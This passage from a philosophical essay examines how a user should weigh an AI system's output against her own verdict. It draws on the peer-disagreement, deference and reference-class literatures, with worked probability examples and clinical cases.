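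Horowitz objects that a level-splitter could give herself an undeservedly good track record. Suppose the user answers all 1,000 questions and keeps her own answer with full confidence in each of the 260 disagreements. She then reasons, "The answer was 'no', I said 'no', and the system said 'yes', so it was wrong." By her count she was right 1,000 times and the system 740 times, when the true figures are 800 and 900. She could conclude that she had never been unreliable. To avoid this conclusion, she would have to refuse to combine things she confidently believes.

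Some akratic states seem rational. Timothy Williamson imagines a clock with no marks on its face and a minute hand that jumps from one minute to the next. Chloe glances at it and is most confident that the hand is at 20 minutes past, though she thinks 19 and 21 quite possible. If the hand is at 20, her confidence in 20 is right, but if it is at 19 or 21, she should have been more confident in that position and less in 20. So she can work out that her confidence in 20 may be too high but cannot be too low, yet many philosophers think she should keep it.

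This does not help the user with the contract. Chloe can foresee that the rational credence will differ from the truth in a particular way. The user expects no such difference, since a contract that supports "yes" usually does allow the customer to cancel. If the user doubts that the clauses support "no", she should also doubt that "no" is the correct answer.

In later work, Lasonen-Aarnio suggests that we evaluate people in two ways. The user who keeps her "no" has responded correctly to the contract, but she shows a habit that will serve her badly in the long run. A user who asks how to treat outputs that contradict her is asking which habit to acquire, and Lasonen-Aarnio can agree with the conciliators about that.

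### When the answer is absurd

A conciliator does not have to take every answer from a reliable source seriously. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, and Elga both discuss a case in which a man calculates each person's share of a restaurant bill as $43 and his friend gets $45. If she instead announces $450, more than the whole bill, he should be almost certain that she has made the mistake, even though her record is as good as his.

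Elga allows for this by counting an answer's absurdity as one of the circumstances of the disagreement. The man can see without relying on the disputed sum that nobody's share exceeds the total. The user with the contract may also feel that "yes" is absurd, but only because she has just concluded "no". A good test is whether the answer would have seemed absurd to her before she started working on the question. Bogardus (2009) finds Christensen's and Elga's treatments of apparent counterexamples unsatisfactory, and offers another explanation based on the difference between knowledge from reports and knowledge from direct acquaintance. Presumably, someone who simply sees that $450 is impossible need not treat that judgment as one more report from a fallible calculator.

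An absurd answer should also lower trust in the source's other answers. Suppose diners use an app to split a bill, and there is a 5% chance that the app is faulty. A faulty app displays a share larger than the whole bill half the time, and a working one does so once in a thousand times. After one such answer, the chance that the app is faulty rises to 96%, and the diners should stop using it.

Ordinary disagreement has a weaker effect of the same kind. The user who gave a 30% chance that the system was no better than a coin toss should expect to disagree with it half the time if that is true, and 26% of the time if the system is good. A single disagreement should therefore raise her suspicion from 30% to about 45%. She relies on her independently known 80% record and does not assume that she won the argument, so this is not the reasoning that Elga calls absurd.

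### What opacity changes

Two friends who disagree about a bill can compare their working and will probably find the mistake in a minute. The user of an opaque system can't do this, so her credence in "yes" stays at 69% until she learns something else, for example by rereading the contract. Under Independence, she may not count "no" still looking right to her as evidence, but she may count how often rereading exposes her mistakes. If it exposes half of them and never leads her to abandon a right answer, reaching "no" again lowers her credence in "yes" to about 53% (0.09 divided by 0.17).

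Opacity also makes the steadfast view harder to apply. In Kelly's examples, people have exactly the same evidence, but the user may not know what evidence the system has. If it has only the contract, a steadfast philosopher can tell her to stay at 99%. If it also draws on court rulings she has never seen, its output is new first-order evidence, which everyone agrees she should take into account. If that evidence is independent of the clauses and the output has its usual ratio of 9, her odds on "no" fall from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1, or about 92%. A steadfast user who does not know which is the case should therefore end up between 92% and 99%. This narrows the gap between the two views, but even 92% is far above the conciliator's 31%.

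### Disagreement in the clinic

Doctors increasingly face this problem with diagnostic systems. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, consider using these systems to give physicians second opinions. Two physicians who disagree about a diagnosis can offer reasons and be persuaded by each other's, but a physician's reasons don't affect how a machine interprets the data. If she adjusts its settings until the result looks sensible, she is only getting it to confirm her own view. Kempt and Nagel think tools such as LIME don't solve the problem, because they list the features that influenced a result and the physician still has to interpret those features as reasons.

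They conclude that a physician in charge who disagrees with a machine can neither confirm its diagnosis nor adequately explain why she rejects it. Under their "rule of disagreement", she must then ask a second physician. If the machine agrees with her, she doesn't need to do anything more. They compare the machine to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before explaining it. We would not let the physician simply adopt his diagnosis, since he can no longer take responsibility for it.

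The comparison supports a conclusion about responsibility but not about credence, because the colleague's track record is as good as it was before he died, even though the physician can no longer learn his reasons. Kempt and Nagel say that a track record is a global argument that does not apply to specific disagreements. But Elga's calculation does apply a track record to a specific disagreement, provided the record comes from similar cases.

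Their rule would work well in the running example. Suppose a second physician is also right 80% of the time, her errors are independent of the others', and the answer she supports is adopted. The first physician and the system agree on 740 of 1,000 cases and are right on 720 of them. The second physician decides the other 260 and gets 208 right. The total is 928 correct, compared with 900 for always following the system, but this requires 260 extra consultations.

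The result depends on the first physician making her diagnosis before she sees the machine's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), a blog post on their proposal, Kempt and Nagel expect some physicians will want to see the machine's diagnosis first and then fit their own to it. They suggest designers could prevent this by building systems that only react to a physician's diagnosis, and also appeal to professional ethics.

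Jongsma and Sand (2022) reply in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement. A physician and a machine may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. They argue that if disagreement calls for another physician, so does agreement. Every case would then need another opinion and the machine would save no time, which they regard as a considerable reason to reject the rule.

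If the physician's and the system's errors are independent, the asymmetry in Kempt and Nagel's rule is defensible. When the two agree, they are right 97% of the time, and a second physician who disagreed would lower that only to 90%, so she could never change which answer was more likely. Jongsma and Sand's argument is much stronger if humans and machines find the same cases difficult. Suppose the physician gets every case wrong that the system gets wrong. They would then agree on 900 cases, 100 of them wrongly, and the system would be right in all 100 disagreements. The second physician, who sees only the disagreements, would wrongly overrule the system in 20 of them. That would leave 880 correct answers, compared with 900 from following the system every time.

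*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) argues against any standard procedure for handling such disagreements. In its main example, a 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An imaginary system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers close monitoring without drugs. The patient has told her they fear bleeding because of earlier bad experiences with these drugs.

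Pozzi and colleagues think it would be too hasty to defer to PE-TER, because good performance does not make a system an expert and Dr Parker has learnt things from the patient that the system may not be able to process. They also criticise guidelines that require humans to be able to overrule AI systems but do not explain when they should. Overruling a machine can do harm. In 2015, staff at the Alton Towers theme park overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system, and five people suffered serious injuries. Consulting a second physician would take time that the patient may not have, and she might recommend a third treatment.

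They recommend finding out what kind of disagreement it is. Dr Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence, give the same evidence different weight, or differ over which risk matters more. Both recommendations are cautious, but one guards against the clot and the other against bleeding. Dr Parker might decide on a short course of blood thinners, which takes account of the output without following it.

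This usefully corrects debates that treat every disagreement as a dispute over one fact. But a compromise between two treatments is not necessarily safer than either, since a short course could cause bleeding and still fail to treat the clot. Pozzi and colleagues fault the guidelines for lacking advice on when to overrule a machine, but they also reject a standard procedure, which leaves Dr Parker with much the same uncertainty.

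A user who disagrees with an output would do well to separate what she believes from what she should do. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the digestive system. The physician suspects a digestive problem and would send the patient home, while the system flags a high probability of a cardiac event and advises admission. Suppose that after weighing the output, the physician puts the probability of a cardiac event at 30%. If sending home a patient with a heart problem is ten times as bad as admitting one without, she should admit anyone whose risk is above about 9% (1 in 11). She should therefore admit this patient, as the system advises, even though she still thinks her own diagnosis is more likely.

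## When the user's own evidence still counts

A user gains by weighing her own verdict with an output only if the verdict still carries information once she has seen the output. Write H for the claim that the answer is "yes", O for the system's output and U for the user's verdict. The output screens off her verdict when

$$P(H \mid O, U) = P(H \mid O)$$

whichever answer each of them gives. If the equation holds, a user who replaces her verdict with the output loses nothing. If it fails, she throws information away.

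*Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) gives the example of a detective who finds a suspect's fingerprints at a crime scene. The prints matter because they suggest that the suspect was there. If the detective already knows that the suspect was there during the crime, the prints add nothing to the case against her.

Good evidence can be redundant. In *Defeaters and Disqualifiers*, Muñoz (2018) imagines that Alice tells you Bob has written to her with some news, and you then read his letter. The letter shows that Alice was right about what he wrote, but her report no longer gives you any reason to believe the news, because it only indicated what the letter said and she would have passed on any mistake in it. By contrast, a newspaper's report of a news agency's story can still count as support after you have read the agency's own text, because the newspaper's editors have probably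 checked the story and might have refused to print it if it were false.

If you knew a source was infallible, its output would make all your other evidence redundant, as Muñoz illustrates with a guru who cannot speak falsely. Being right 90% of the time is not enough by itself to make a system's output do the same. Whether a user's own verdict adds any evidence once she has seen the output depends on how her mistakes are related to the system's.

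### Two users with the same record

In the running example, the user's mistakes are independent of the system's. As we saw, her credence in the system's answer should be 97% when she agrees with it and 69% when she doesn't, so the output does not screen off her verdict.

Now take a second user, who looks up her answers on a website. Unknown to her, the site's owners copy their answers from the same system, and a fault in their software reverses one answer in eight (12.5%) at random. She is right when the site passes on a correct answer or reverses a wrong one:

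$$0.9 \times 0.875 + 0.1 \times 0.125 = 0.7875 + 0.0125 = 0.80$$

Her record is therefore as good as the first user's. But when her answer differs from the system's, this shows only that the fault has struck, and it strikes right and wrong answers equally often. Her credence in the system's answer should be 90% whether or not she agrees with it. Over 2,000 questions, the two users compare as follows:

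| | Independent errors | Noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| User and system agree | 1,480 | 1,750 |
| System right when they agree | 1,440 (97%) | 1,575 (90%) |
| User and system disagree | 520 | 250 |
| System right when they disagree | 360 (69%) | 225 (90%) |

As before, we can score each policy by the average squared error of the user's credences, where lower is better. Replacing scores 0.090 for both users, because it ignores their verdicts. If the first user weighs, she gives the system's answer 36/37 when they agree and 9/13 when they disagree, which is also how often it is right, so her score is

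$$0.74 \times \tfrac{36}{37} \times \tfrac{1}{37} + 0.26 \times \tfrac{9}{13} \times \tfrac{4}{13} \approx 0.075$$

Suppose the second user weighs in the same way, wrongly assuming that her errors are independent. She also gives the system's answer 36/37 when they agree and 9/13 when they disagree, but it is right 90% of the time in both cases:

$$\text{agree: } 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{37}\right)^2 + 0.1 \times \left(\tfrac{36}{37}\right)^2 \approx 0.0953$$

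$$\text{disagree: } 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{4}{13}\right)^2 + 0.1 \times \left(\tfrac{9}{13}\right)^2 \approx 0.1331$$

$$\text{overall: } 0.875 \times 0.0953 + 0.125 \times 0.1331 \approx 0.100$$

Weighing scores better than replacing for the first user (0.075 versus 0.090, where lower is better) but worse for the second (0.100 versus 0.090). The second user is too confident when she and the system agree and not confident enough when they disagree.

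A user who doesn't know which position she is in doesn't have to choose between the two policies. Suppose she thinks that independent errors and a noisy copy are equally likely. Disagreement is about twice as common if her errors are independent (26% against 12.5%), so each disagreement is some evidence of independence. Her credence in the system's answer should be about 76% after one disagreement and about 93% after one agreement. These credences score 0.085 on average (lower is better), compared with 0.087 if she always assumed her errors were independent.

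### Does a verdict replace the evidence behind it?

These calculations use the user's verdict and her record, but not the wrinkles she saw in the photograph. Leaving out the wrinkles assumes that her verdict screens off the evidence that led to it, a principle Weatherson calls "Judgments Screen Evidence".

The principle has some appeal. If a sensible person judges from some evidence that a claim is true, her judgement is a reason for other people to believe it, and presumably for her too. But if she added the judgement to the evidence, she would count the evidence twice, since she based the judgement only on that evidence. She avoids this by counting only the judgement.

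Weatherson argues that Elga's equal weight view depends on the principle. Suppose two equally reliable people reach opposite answers from the same evidence. If the evidence still counts after their verdicts cancel out, it can break the tie, and the person who read it correctly has reason to stay more confident in her own answer.

He rejects the principle because it leads to a regress:

1. Someone judges a claim on the basis of her evidence. By the principle, the judgement screens off the evidence, so the judgement is all she has left.
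2. She now considers what the judgement supports and makes a second judgement on that basis.
3. By the same principle, the second judgement screens off the first, a third screens off the second, and so on.
4. She is left with no evidence that some later judgement does not screen off.

Weatherson argues that a rational person can make a judgement that she would not endorse after learning that she had made it. If he is right, we cannot show that the regress is harmless by assuming that all the judgements agree. His example is a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident. When the fan's credence in a result is x, the evidence supports x + sin(2πx)/50. A credence of 75% should therefore have been 73%, but a credence of 73% should have been about 71%, and further corrections take him towards 50%. The only credences he could endorse are 0, 50% and 100%. Yet if he knows that the home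 team is much stronger, and that stronger teams usually but not always win, his credence in a home win should be high but below 100%.

Another reply is to stop the regress after one step, so that the first judgement screens off the evidence but the second does not screen off the first. Weatherson sees no reason to correct a judgement for known faults but not correct the correction. If the process has to stop somewhere, he thinks it should stop at the original evidence. Someone who knows that a basket holds only two apples and two oranges should believe that it holds four pieces of fruit, even if she has sometimes got simple sums wrong.

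A user with a track record has a better reason to stop after one correction. Her 80% record covers only first answers, so it doesn't show how accurate her credences are after she has used it to correct them. If she later finds that the corrected credences are still too high, she can adjust them again. The baseball fan's formula would likewise apply only to his uncorrected credences, unless someone had shown that the corrected ones were just as overconfident.

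Weatherson also describes Helen, a doctor twelve hours into a shift. She concludes that a certain dose of a drug is probably right for her patient, although further tests could rule out causes of the symptoms that would make the dose harmful. Doctors this far into a shift are usually too cautious, and she has no reason to think she is an exception. Weatherson argues that if her judgement replaced the medical evidence, she should allow for the excess caution and prescribe without testing, which would be terrible practice. This argument seems weaker than the regress argument. Allowing for caution might raise her credence from 80% to 85%, which may still be too low to skip the tests when a mistake could badly harm the patient.

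But he is right that judgements do not always screen off evidence. The user who found 200 of 1,000 faces easy was right on 95% of those and about 76% of the rest. Even once we know that she answered "no", how likely she is to be right still depends on whether she found the face easy. She should therefore use the most specific record she has of her own accuracy. Even a conciliator can let her count the fact that she is right 95% of the time on faces with wrinkles like these, although her reasoning that the wrinkles prove the man is over 21 is in dispute.

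### Matching an expert's number

Philosophers who study deference formally usually imagine an expert who gives a probability instead of a plain "yes" or "no". A deference principle ties one's own credence to that probability. The simplest version, for a person with credences C and a claim A, is

$$C(A \mid \text{the expert's probability for } A \text{ is } n) = n$$

Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives the example of a weather app that unexpectedly shows a 30% chance of a hurricane in London on Thursday. If you follow the deference rule, your credence becomes 30%. Without the rule, you would need a prior credence in a hurricane and an estimate of how likely the app was to show exactly 30% if one were coming. Few people have either, and Roussos doubts that an ignorant prior should matter much once a good forecaster has given a probability. He accepts that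 the rule idealises real experts by assuming they are perfectly calibrated, but thinks people will usually do better by following them than by keeping their original opinions.

The rule is weaker than preemption, though it may look the same in symbols, because it covers only what the user should believe when she learns the expert's probability and nothing else. If we read a "yes" from the system in the running example as a probability of 90%, the user whose errors are independent of the system's follows the rule, because the output alone takes her to 90%. Her credence should still fall to 69% when she adds her own "no".

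For preemption we need a version that continues to hold as she learns more. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, finds one in David Lewis's principle that credences should follow objective chances. The expert's probability must fix hers even when she also has any "admissible" evidence F:

$$C(A \mid \text{the expert's probability for } A \text{ is } n, \text{ and } F) = n$$

Evidence is admissible, roughly, if you should still defer after you get it. If we replace F with the user's verdict, we get the screening-off equation again. So supporters of weighing and preemption can both accept the simple rule but disagree about whether the user's own evidence is admissible.

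Gallow suggests that, in many cases, evidence is admissible if it might be the expert's total evidence. This is plausible, since the expert's probability already takes that evidence into account. But the user's verdict on a photograph is not part of the system's evidence, even if the photograph is.

The philosopher Ned Hall distinguished experts who have more data from experts who judge data better. The simple rule of matching the expert's probability suits an expert whose data include everything the user knows. If the expert is only a better judge, the user should want to know what the expert would conclude given the user's evidence too. Suppose a system reads heart scans better than any doctor but receives only the scan, and a doctor knows that her patient fainted yesterday. She should want the probability the system would give for a patient with this scan who had also fainted. If the system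 accepts written notes, she can add the fainting and run it again. Otherwise she has to combine the system's probability with the fainting herself.

A person could try to treat both the system and herself as experts. She would adopt either one's probability when she has only that one, and settle somewhere in between when she has both. The user in the running example seems to do this when she and the system disagree, since her final probability of 69% lies between 90% and 20%. But when they agree, her final probability is 97%, which is higher than both 90% and 80%.

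Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, reports a theorem by Snow Zhang about two experts who might disagree and who can each give only finitely many probabilities. No one can match each expert when she hears that expert alone and also always land strictly between them when she hears both and they differ. Weatherson shows that doing both is possible if the experts can give infinitely many probabilities. In the finite case, a user who plans always to settle between the system's figure and her own cannot also treat each figure, taken alone, as the right one to match.

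### Experts who doubt themselves

Matching becomes harder if the expert isn't sure that they are the expert. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call such experts modest in *Deference Done Better*. Suppose a user wants to follow the better of two forecasters, Ann and Ben, but doesn't know which one is better. Ann is 70% confident that she is the better forecaster, and Ben is 60% confident that he is.

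The Reflection principle extends the simple rule to all of an expert's opinions at once. On the supposition that the expert has a certain set of probabilities, you should adopt the whole set. Gallow proves that this is equivalent to matching the expert claim by claim, except in some contrived cases that he thinks philosophers can ignore. Reflection fails in this case because, on the supposition that Ann is the better forecaster, the user is certain that Ann is better. Reflection requires the user to adopt Ann's opinions, and Ann is only 70% confident that she is the better forecaster.

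Hall, Lewis and Elga have defended a repair, usually called New Reflection, in which you adopt the opinions that the expert *would* have after learning that she is the expert. If Ann learnt that she was the better forecaster, she too would be certain of it, so the contradiction disappears.

Dorst and colleagues argue that the repair allows too much. In a modified version of the example, Ann is 80% confident that Ben is the better forecaster, and Ben is 80% confident that Ann is. The user gives each of them a 50% chance of being better. She satisfies New Reflection, because either forecaster would correct the mistake after learning the truth. But she knows that the better forecaster is currently wrong about who is better. If she let that person place an even £1 bet on the question for her, she would be certain to lose, whereas she could expect to break even by choosing for herself.

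They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision, given your own aims, with the expert's probabilities rather than your current credences. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. Ann and Ben would qualify if Ann were 90% confident in herself and Ben 80% confident in himself. Whichever was better would then be closer to the truth than the user, although neither would be certain.

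The matching condition on credences is Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t, your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, must also be at least t:

$$E_{\text{you}}(X \mid \text{the expert's estimate of } X \geq t) \geq t$$

Dorst and colleagues prove that you satisfy this condition exactly when you would let the expert make every decision for you. The condition is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every measure of accuracy that Dorst and colleagues consider reasonable. They assume a finite number of possibilities. Weatherson (2026) denies that the link between trust and decisions holds in general when there are infinitely many.

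The condition covers quantities because trust about individual claims is not enough. Dorst and colleagues describe a bet that pays 29 in one situation, loses 3 in a second and loses 13 in a third. A user gives these situations probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, so she expects to lose 0.26 on average. Her credences meet the threshold condition for every yes/no claim about the situations. But the expert has one of three possible sets of probabilities, and he would accept the bet with any of them, so she would do better to refuse it herself than to let him decide.

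### A forecaster worth trusting but not copying

In practice people defer to experts only on some questions, and on a single question one can trust an expert in this sense without matching her number, even if she has no doubts about her expertise. Dorst and colleagues give an abstract example that we can turn into a weather forecast. There are four equally common kinds of day:

| Kind of day | Forecast chance of rain | Weather |
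|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Rain |
| 2 | 60% | Rain |
| 3 | 60% | Dry |
| 4 | 0% | Dry |

Before hearing the forecast, a user who knows all this should give rain a 50% chance. If she hears "60%", she should stay at 50%, because it rains on half of the days with that forecast. So she does not match the forecaster, but she does satisfy the threshold condition, because it rains on two thirds of the days when the forecast is at least 60% and on one third of the days when it is at most 60%.

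Suppose the user can pay 55p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains. If she relied on her original 50%, she would always refuse and make nothing. If she adopted the forecaster's probabilities, she would bet on the first three kinds of day, win twice and gain 35p over four days. If she used the forecasts but treated "60%" as 50%, she would bet only on the first kind of day and gain 45p. Her average squared error would be 0.25 if she ignored the forecasts, 0.13 if she copied them and 0.125 if she corrected them. So even when a forecaster is better than the user on every bet about rain, the user can still improve on the forecasts, provided she knows how often "60%" forecasts come true.

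The same test applies to the two users in the running example. Suppose acting on an answer gains 1 point if it is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, so acting raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. Before looking at the questions, either user would gladly rely on the system's 90% accuracy to decide whether to act. Over 1,000 questions, acting on every output would gain 900 points and lose 400, for a net gain of 500.

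The user with independent errors can score higher by acting only on outputs that match her own answers. There are 740 of these, and 720 are right, which gives her 720 − 80 = 640 points. If the user with the noisy copy did the same, she would act on 875 outputs, of which 787.5 would be right on average. She would score only 437.5 points, so she should keep acting on every output.

### Finding out which case applies

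A user can check what information the system received. Anything relevant she knows that it did not receive, like the age of a former classmate, still counts as evidence. If the system received all her evidence, only her own judgment of that evidence could still add something.

It also helps to ask where the user's own verdict came from. If she formed it after seeing the output, or learnt to judge such cases from the system's past answers, her verdict may be close to a noisy copy of the system's. She and the system can also share mistakes without either copying the other, for example if she studied a textbook that the developers included in the training data. She could not then detect the connection by remembering how she reached her answer or by checking a list of the system's inputs.

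But she can discover shared mistakes by counting. For every 100 questions, the system gets 10 more right than she does. Where they agree on a yes/no question, they are both right or both wrong, so the system must gain all 10 where they disagree. If they disagree on 26 questions in 100, the system must be right on 18 and the user on 8. If d is the proportion of questions on which they disagree,

$$P(\text{system right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.9 - 0.8}{2d}$$

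This gives 69% when d is 26% and 90% when d is 12.5%, as before. With these two records, d must be between 10% and 30%, so the system's answer is always at least about 67% likely to be right when the two disagree. When d is below 12.5%, a disagreement should make the user more confident in the system than the output alone would. At the lower limit of 10%, the physician made every mistake that the system made, so the system was right in every disagreement.

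She can count disagreements without knowing the correct answers, although someone needed them to establish the two records. She only has to write down her own answer before she looks at each output. Over 100 questions, she should expect about 26 disagreements if her errors are independent and 12 or 13 if she is a noisy copy. That difference is usually large enough to tell the two apart.

However, the count and the answer it gives are both averages. A user might make the same mistakes as the system on blurred photographs and quite different ones on sharp photographs. If she pools the two, she will give her own verdict too much weight on the blurred photographs and too little on the sharp ones. She should keep separate counts and accuracy figures for any kinds of question she can tell apart in advance.

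## Whether the track record covers the output at hand

Suppose the user in the running example asks whether the person in a blurred passport photograph is over 21, and the system answers "yes". Testers got its 90% figure from 1,000 photographs of many kinds. That figure is a good guide to this answer only if the system does about as well on photographs like hers as it did on the whole set.

### Choosing a reference class

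A reference class is the set of cases from which someone takes a reliability figure. Every photograph belongs to many such classes, and the system may do better on some than on others. Suppose the test results were these:

| Class | Photographs | System right | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Passport photographs | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Blurred photographs | 100 | 60 | 60% |
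| Blurred passport photographs | 2 | 1 | 50% |

All four figures are accurate, and the user's photograph belongs to all four classes. Deciding which figure to apply is the reference class problem. Philosophers usually treat it as a problem for frequentists, who define the probability of an event by how often such events occur. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other accounts of probability face versions of it, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. So the user can't avoid the problem by calling the 90% her credence, because she still has to choose which record to base that credence on.

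A narrower class is usually more relevant but contains fewer cases. A sample of 1,000 photographs is enough to estimate overall accuracy to within about two percentage points. The 100 blurred photographs in that sample give an estimate for blurred photographs only to within about ten points, and two blurred passport photographs provide almost no evidence.

She could try to combine the larger classes. The system's overall odds of being right are 9 to 1. For passport photographs they are 49 to 1, which is 5.4 times better, and for blurred photographs they are 1.5 to 1, which is 6 times worse. If the two effects multiply, the odds for a blurred passport photograph are about 8 to 1, or 89%. But perhaps passport photographs are easy because they show fine detail in even light. Blur would then remove most of the advantage, and the true figure would be closer to 60%. A tester could find out by collecting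 another hundred blurred passport photographs of people whose ages she knows. The user has to rely on what she knows about how such systems work, and may have to settle for a credence between the two figures.

The choice of class can also change whether the user or the system counts as more reliable. Suppose the user, working alone, is right on 75 of the 100 blurred photographs and 725 of the other 900, so her overall record is still 80%. If she and the system disagree about a blurred photograph, the system's answer is 69% likely to be right given their overall records, but only 33% likely given their records on blurred photographs, assuming their errors on blurred photographs are independent.

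*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* raises this difficulty for comparisons between doctors and diagnostic systems. Researchers can compare them across the whole population, in one community, or among patients with a particular disease. These comparisons may favour different sides, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the others. That seems too pessimistic for a single patient, because her doctor has a reason to prefer the narrowest class that contains enough cases, provided that its defining features plausibly affect accuracy. Still, two sensible doctors could follow this rule and choose different classes.

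### Surprising answers

An output can also differ from the test questions in how improbable it was beforehand. Take a better system, which is right 99% of the time on yes/no questions, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no". It affirms a claim that the user had given a credence of 1 in 10,000. Her new odds are

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times \frac{0.99}{0.01} = \frac{1}{101}$$

which is a credence of about 1%. Out of a million such claims, 100 are true and the system affirms 99 of them, but it also affirms 9,999 of the false ones.

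Now suppose the same system has to name the winning ticket in a lottery with a million tickets. It is again right 99% of the time, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the 999,999 losing tickets. It names ticket 372,914. Beforehand, the chance that this ticket had won was only one in a million, so the answer is a hundred times less probable than the claim in the first case. Yet the user should now be 99% confident in it:

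$$\frac{1}{999{,}999} \times \frac{0.99}{0.01/999{,}999} = \frac{99}{1}$$

The two cases differ in what happens when the system makes a mistake. If the claim in the first case is false, any mistake produces a "yes", so the chance of a false "yes" is 1 in 100. If ticket 372,914 has lost, a mistake will almost certainly produce some other number, and the chance that the system would wrongly name this ticket is about 1 in 100 million.

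Philosophers were already arguing about this contrast in the eighteenth century. David Hume held in "Of Miracles" (1748) that anyone who hears a report of a miracle should ask which is less likely, that the event happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken. Richard Price, the minister who prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication, replied in 1767 that people rightly believe an ordinary report of a lottery result, although the odds against any particular result are enormous. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, argues that Price worked on the essay because he wanted to refute Hume.

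An essay on the secular website Internet Infidels gives a modern version of Price's reply. Suppose the *Arizona Republic* reports that the essay's writer has won the lottery. His chance of winning was lower than the percentage of the newspaper's reports that are wrong, so readers who took Hume's rule literally would disbelieve the story. Another essay on the site explains why lotteries differ from miracles. A person's chance of being named as the winner is about as low as her chance of winning, whereas people often report miracles that did not happen.

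A defender of Hume can say that we should compare the event's probability with the chance of this particular false report, not with the witness's general error rate. Under that rule, the lottery result is believable, because its probability of one in a million is far higher than the one in 100 million chance of that false report. The claim in the first calculation is not believable, because its probability of 1 in 10,000 is far lower than the 1 in 100 chance of a false report. Whether Hume meant this is a separate question, and Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, describes both the interpretation and the assessment of Hume's argument as highly controversial.

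Price also thought that Hume had underestimated the combined evidence of several witnesses. According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), he argued that independent witnesses, even fallible ones, can together overcome a great improbability. If a second system with the same record affirms the 1-in-10,000 claim, the user's credence rises from 1% to about 50%, and a third raises it to 99%. This calculation requires the systems' errors to be independent, which is doubtful if their developers trained them on the same data.

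The lottery calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are spread evenly across the tickets. Suppose the system returns ticket 000,001 half the time when it fails to find the result. If it names that ticket, the user's credence that the ticket won should be only about 0.02%, even though the system is still right 99% of the time overall. Similarly, a chatbot that can't identify the author of an obscure book might tend to name a famous one. When an answer is surprising, the user should consider what the system would probably return if it were wrong. An odd and specific answer may be more credible than one the system tends to give when it fails.

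The yes/no calculation also assumes that the system is no less likely to affirm a very improbable falsehood than an ordinary one. Suppose the user had asked, "Did ticket 372,914 win?" Using the 99% figure, a "yes" should raise her credence only to about 0.01%. But a system that looks up the winning number would hardly ever say that a losing ticket had won, so its general record on yes/no questions is the wrong one to use.

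If the system affirms only 1 in 10,000 false claims that seem as unlikely as the one in the first calculation, its "yes" should leave her about 50% confident in the claim instead of 1%. A test of a few hundred ordinary questions can't distinguish this error rate from the one in the first calculation. Testers would need tens of thousands of false claims that seem this unlikely to measure the lower rate, and hardly any users will have seen such a test.

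### Rare but serious errors

An accuracy percentage counts every mistake equally. In a 2020 talk, Humphreys argued that this is a reason not to base the justification for an algorithm's outputs on reliability. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) sets out his argument and replies to it. Humphreys is concerned with "statistically insignificant but serious errors", which are too rare to change the percentage, and he thinks such an error can oblige us to stop treating an algorithm as reliable. In Durán's example, a forensic program that has nearly always identified the right suspect picks out an innocent person.

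Durán also discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path. The software failed because a figure for horizontal velocity was too large for the format used to store it. The software had worked on Ariane 4 and in testing, so one failure barely lowered its success rate, but nobody could reasonably have relied on it for another Ariane 5.

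Durán accepts that Humphreys has raised a serious problem for computational reliabilism but thinks reliabilists can answer it. He first separates random errors from systematic ones. If someone reruns the algorithm under similar conditions and gets the same serious error, the error is almost certainly systematic. If it does not recur, they may attribute it to bad luck and keep treating the algorithm as reliable.

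A systematic error shows that something was wrong with the evidence of reliability. Durán distinguishes three faults:

- The evidence may hold only under certain conditions. A face-recognition system that worked well on uncovered faces may fail when people start to wear surgical masks. Users should then suspend their trust until the old conditions return or developers fix the system, just as people suspend their trust in their eyesight in fog.
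- It may be evidence of the wrong kind. Durán again cites the network that labelled faces "criminal", whose developers relied on accuracy alone. If a better indicator of reliability is available and counts against the output, users have to accept it.
- Some evidence may be missing. NarxCare, a system that assesses patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Nobody had allowed for this, so Durán relies on doctors and the wider community to scrutinise outputs when a lot depends on them.

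The test for random errors is weaker than it looks, because it shows whether one error recurs and not how common such errors are. Suppose a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random makes a serious error in one run out of 20. A second run will usually go well, so the user will blame bad luck, although the chatbot is dangerous. Meanwhile, a program that always returns the same output for the same input will repeat its error every time, even if no other input would cause one. (Durán grants that it is not always possible or sensible to run an algorithm again, as with the Ariane launch, and treats that failure as a fault in the evidence.)

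His treatment of the masks is more convincing, and it amounts to dividing the reference class. Suppose a user thinks the system's accuracy on masked faces is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. She then expects it to be right 70% of the time on those faces. It misidentifies someone in a mask. That mistake is five times as likely if the accuracy is 50%, so she should now expect the system to be right only 57% of the time on masked faces. Her estimate for uncovered faces need not change.

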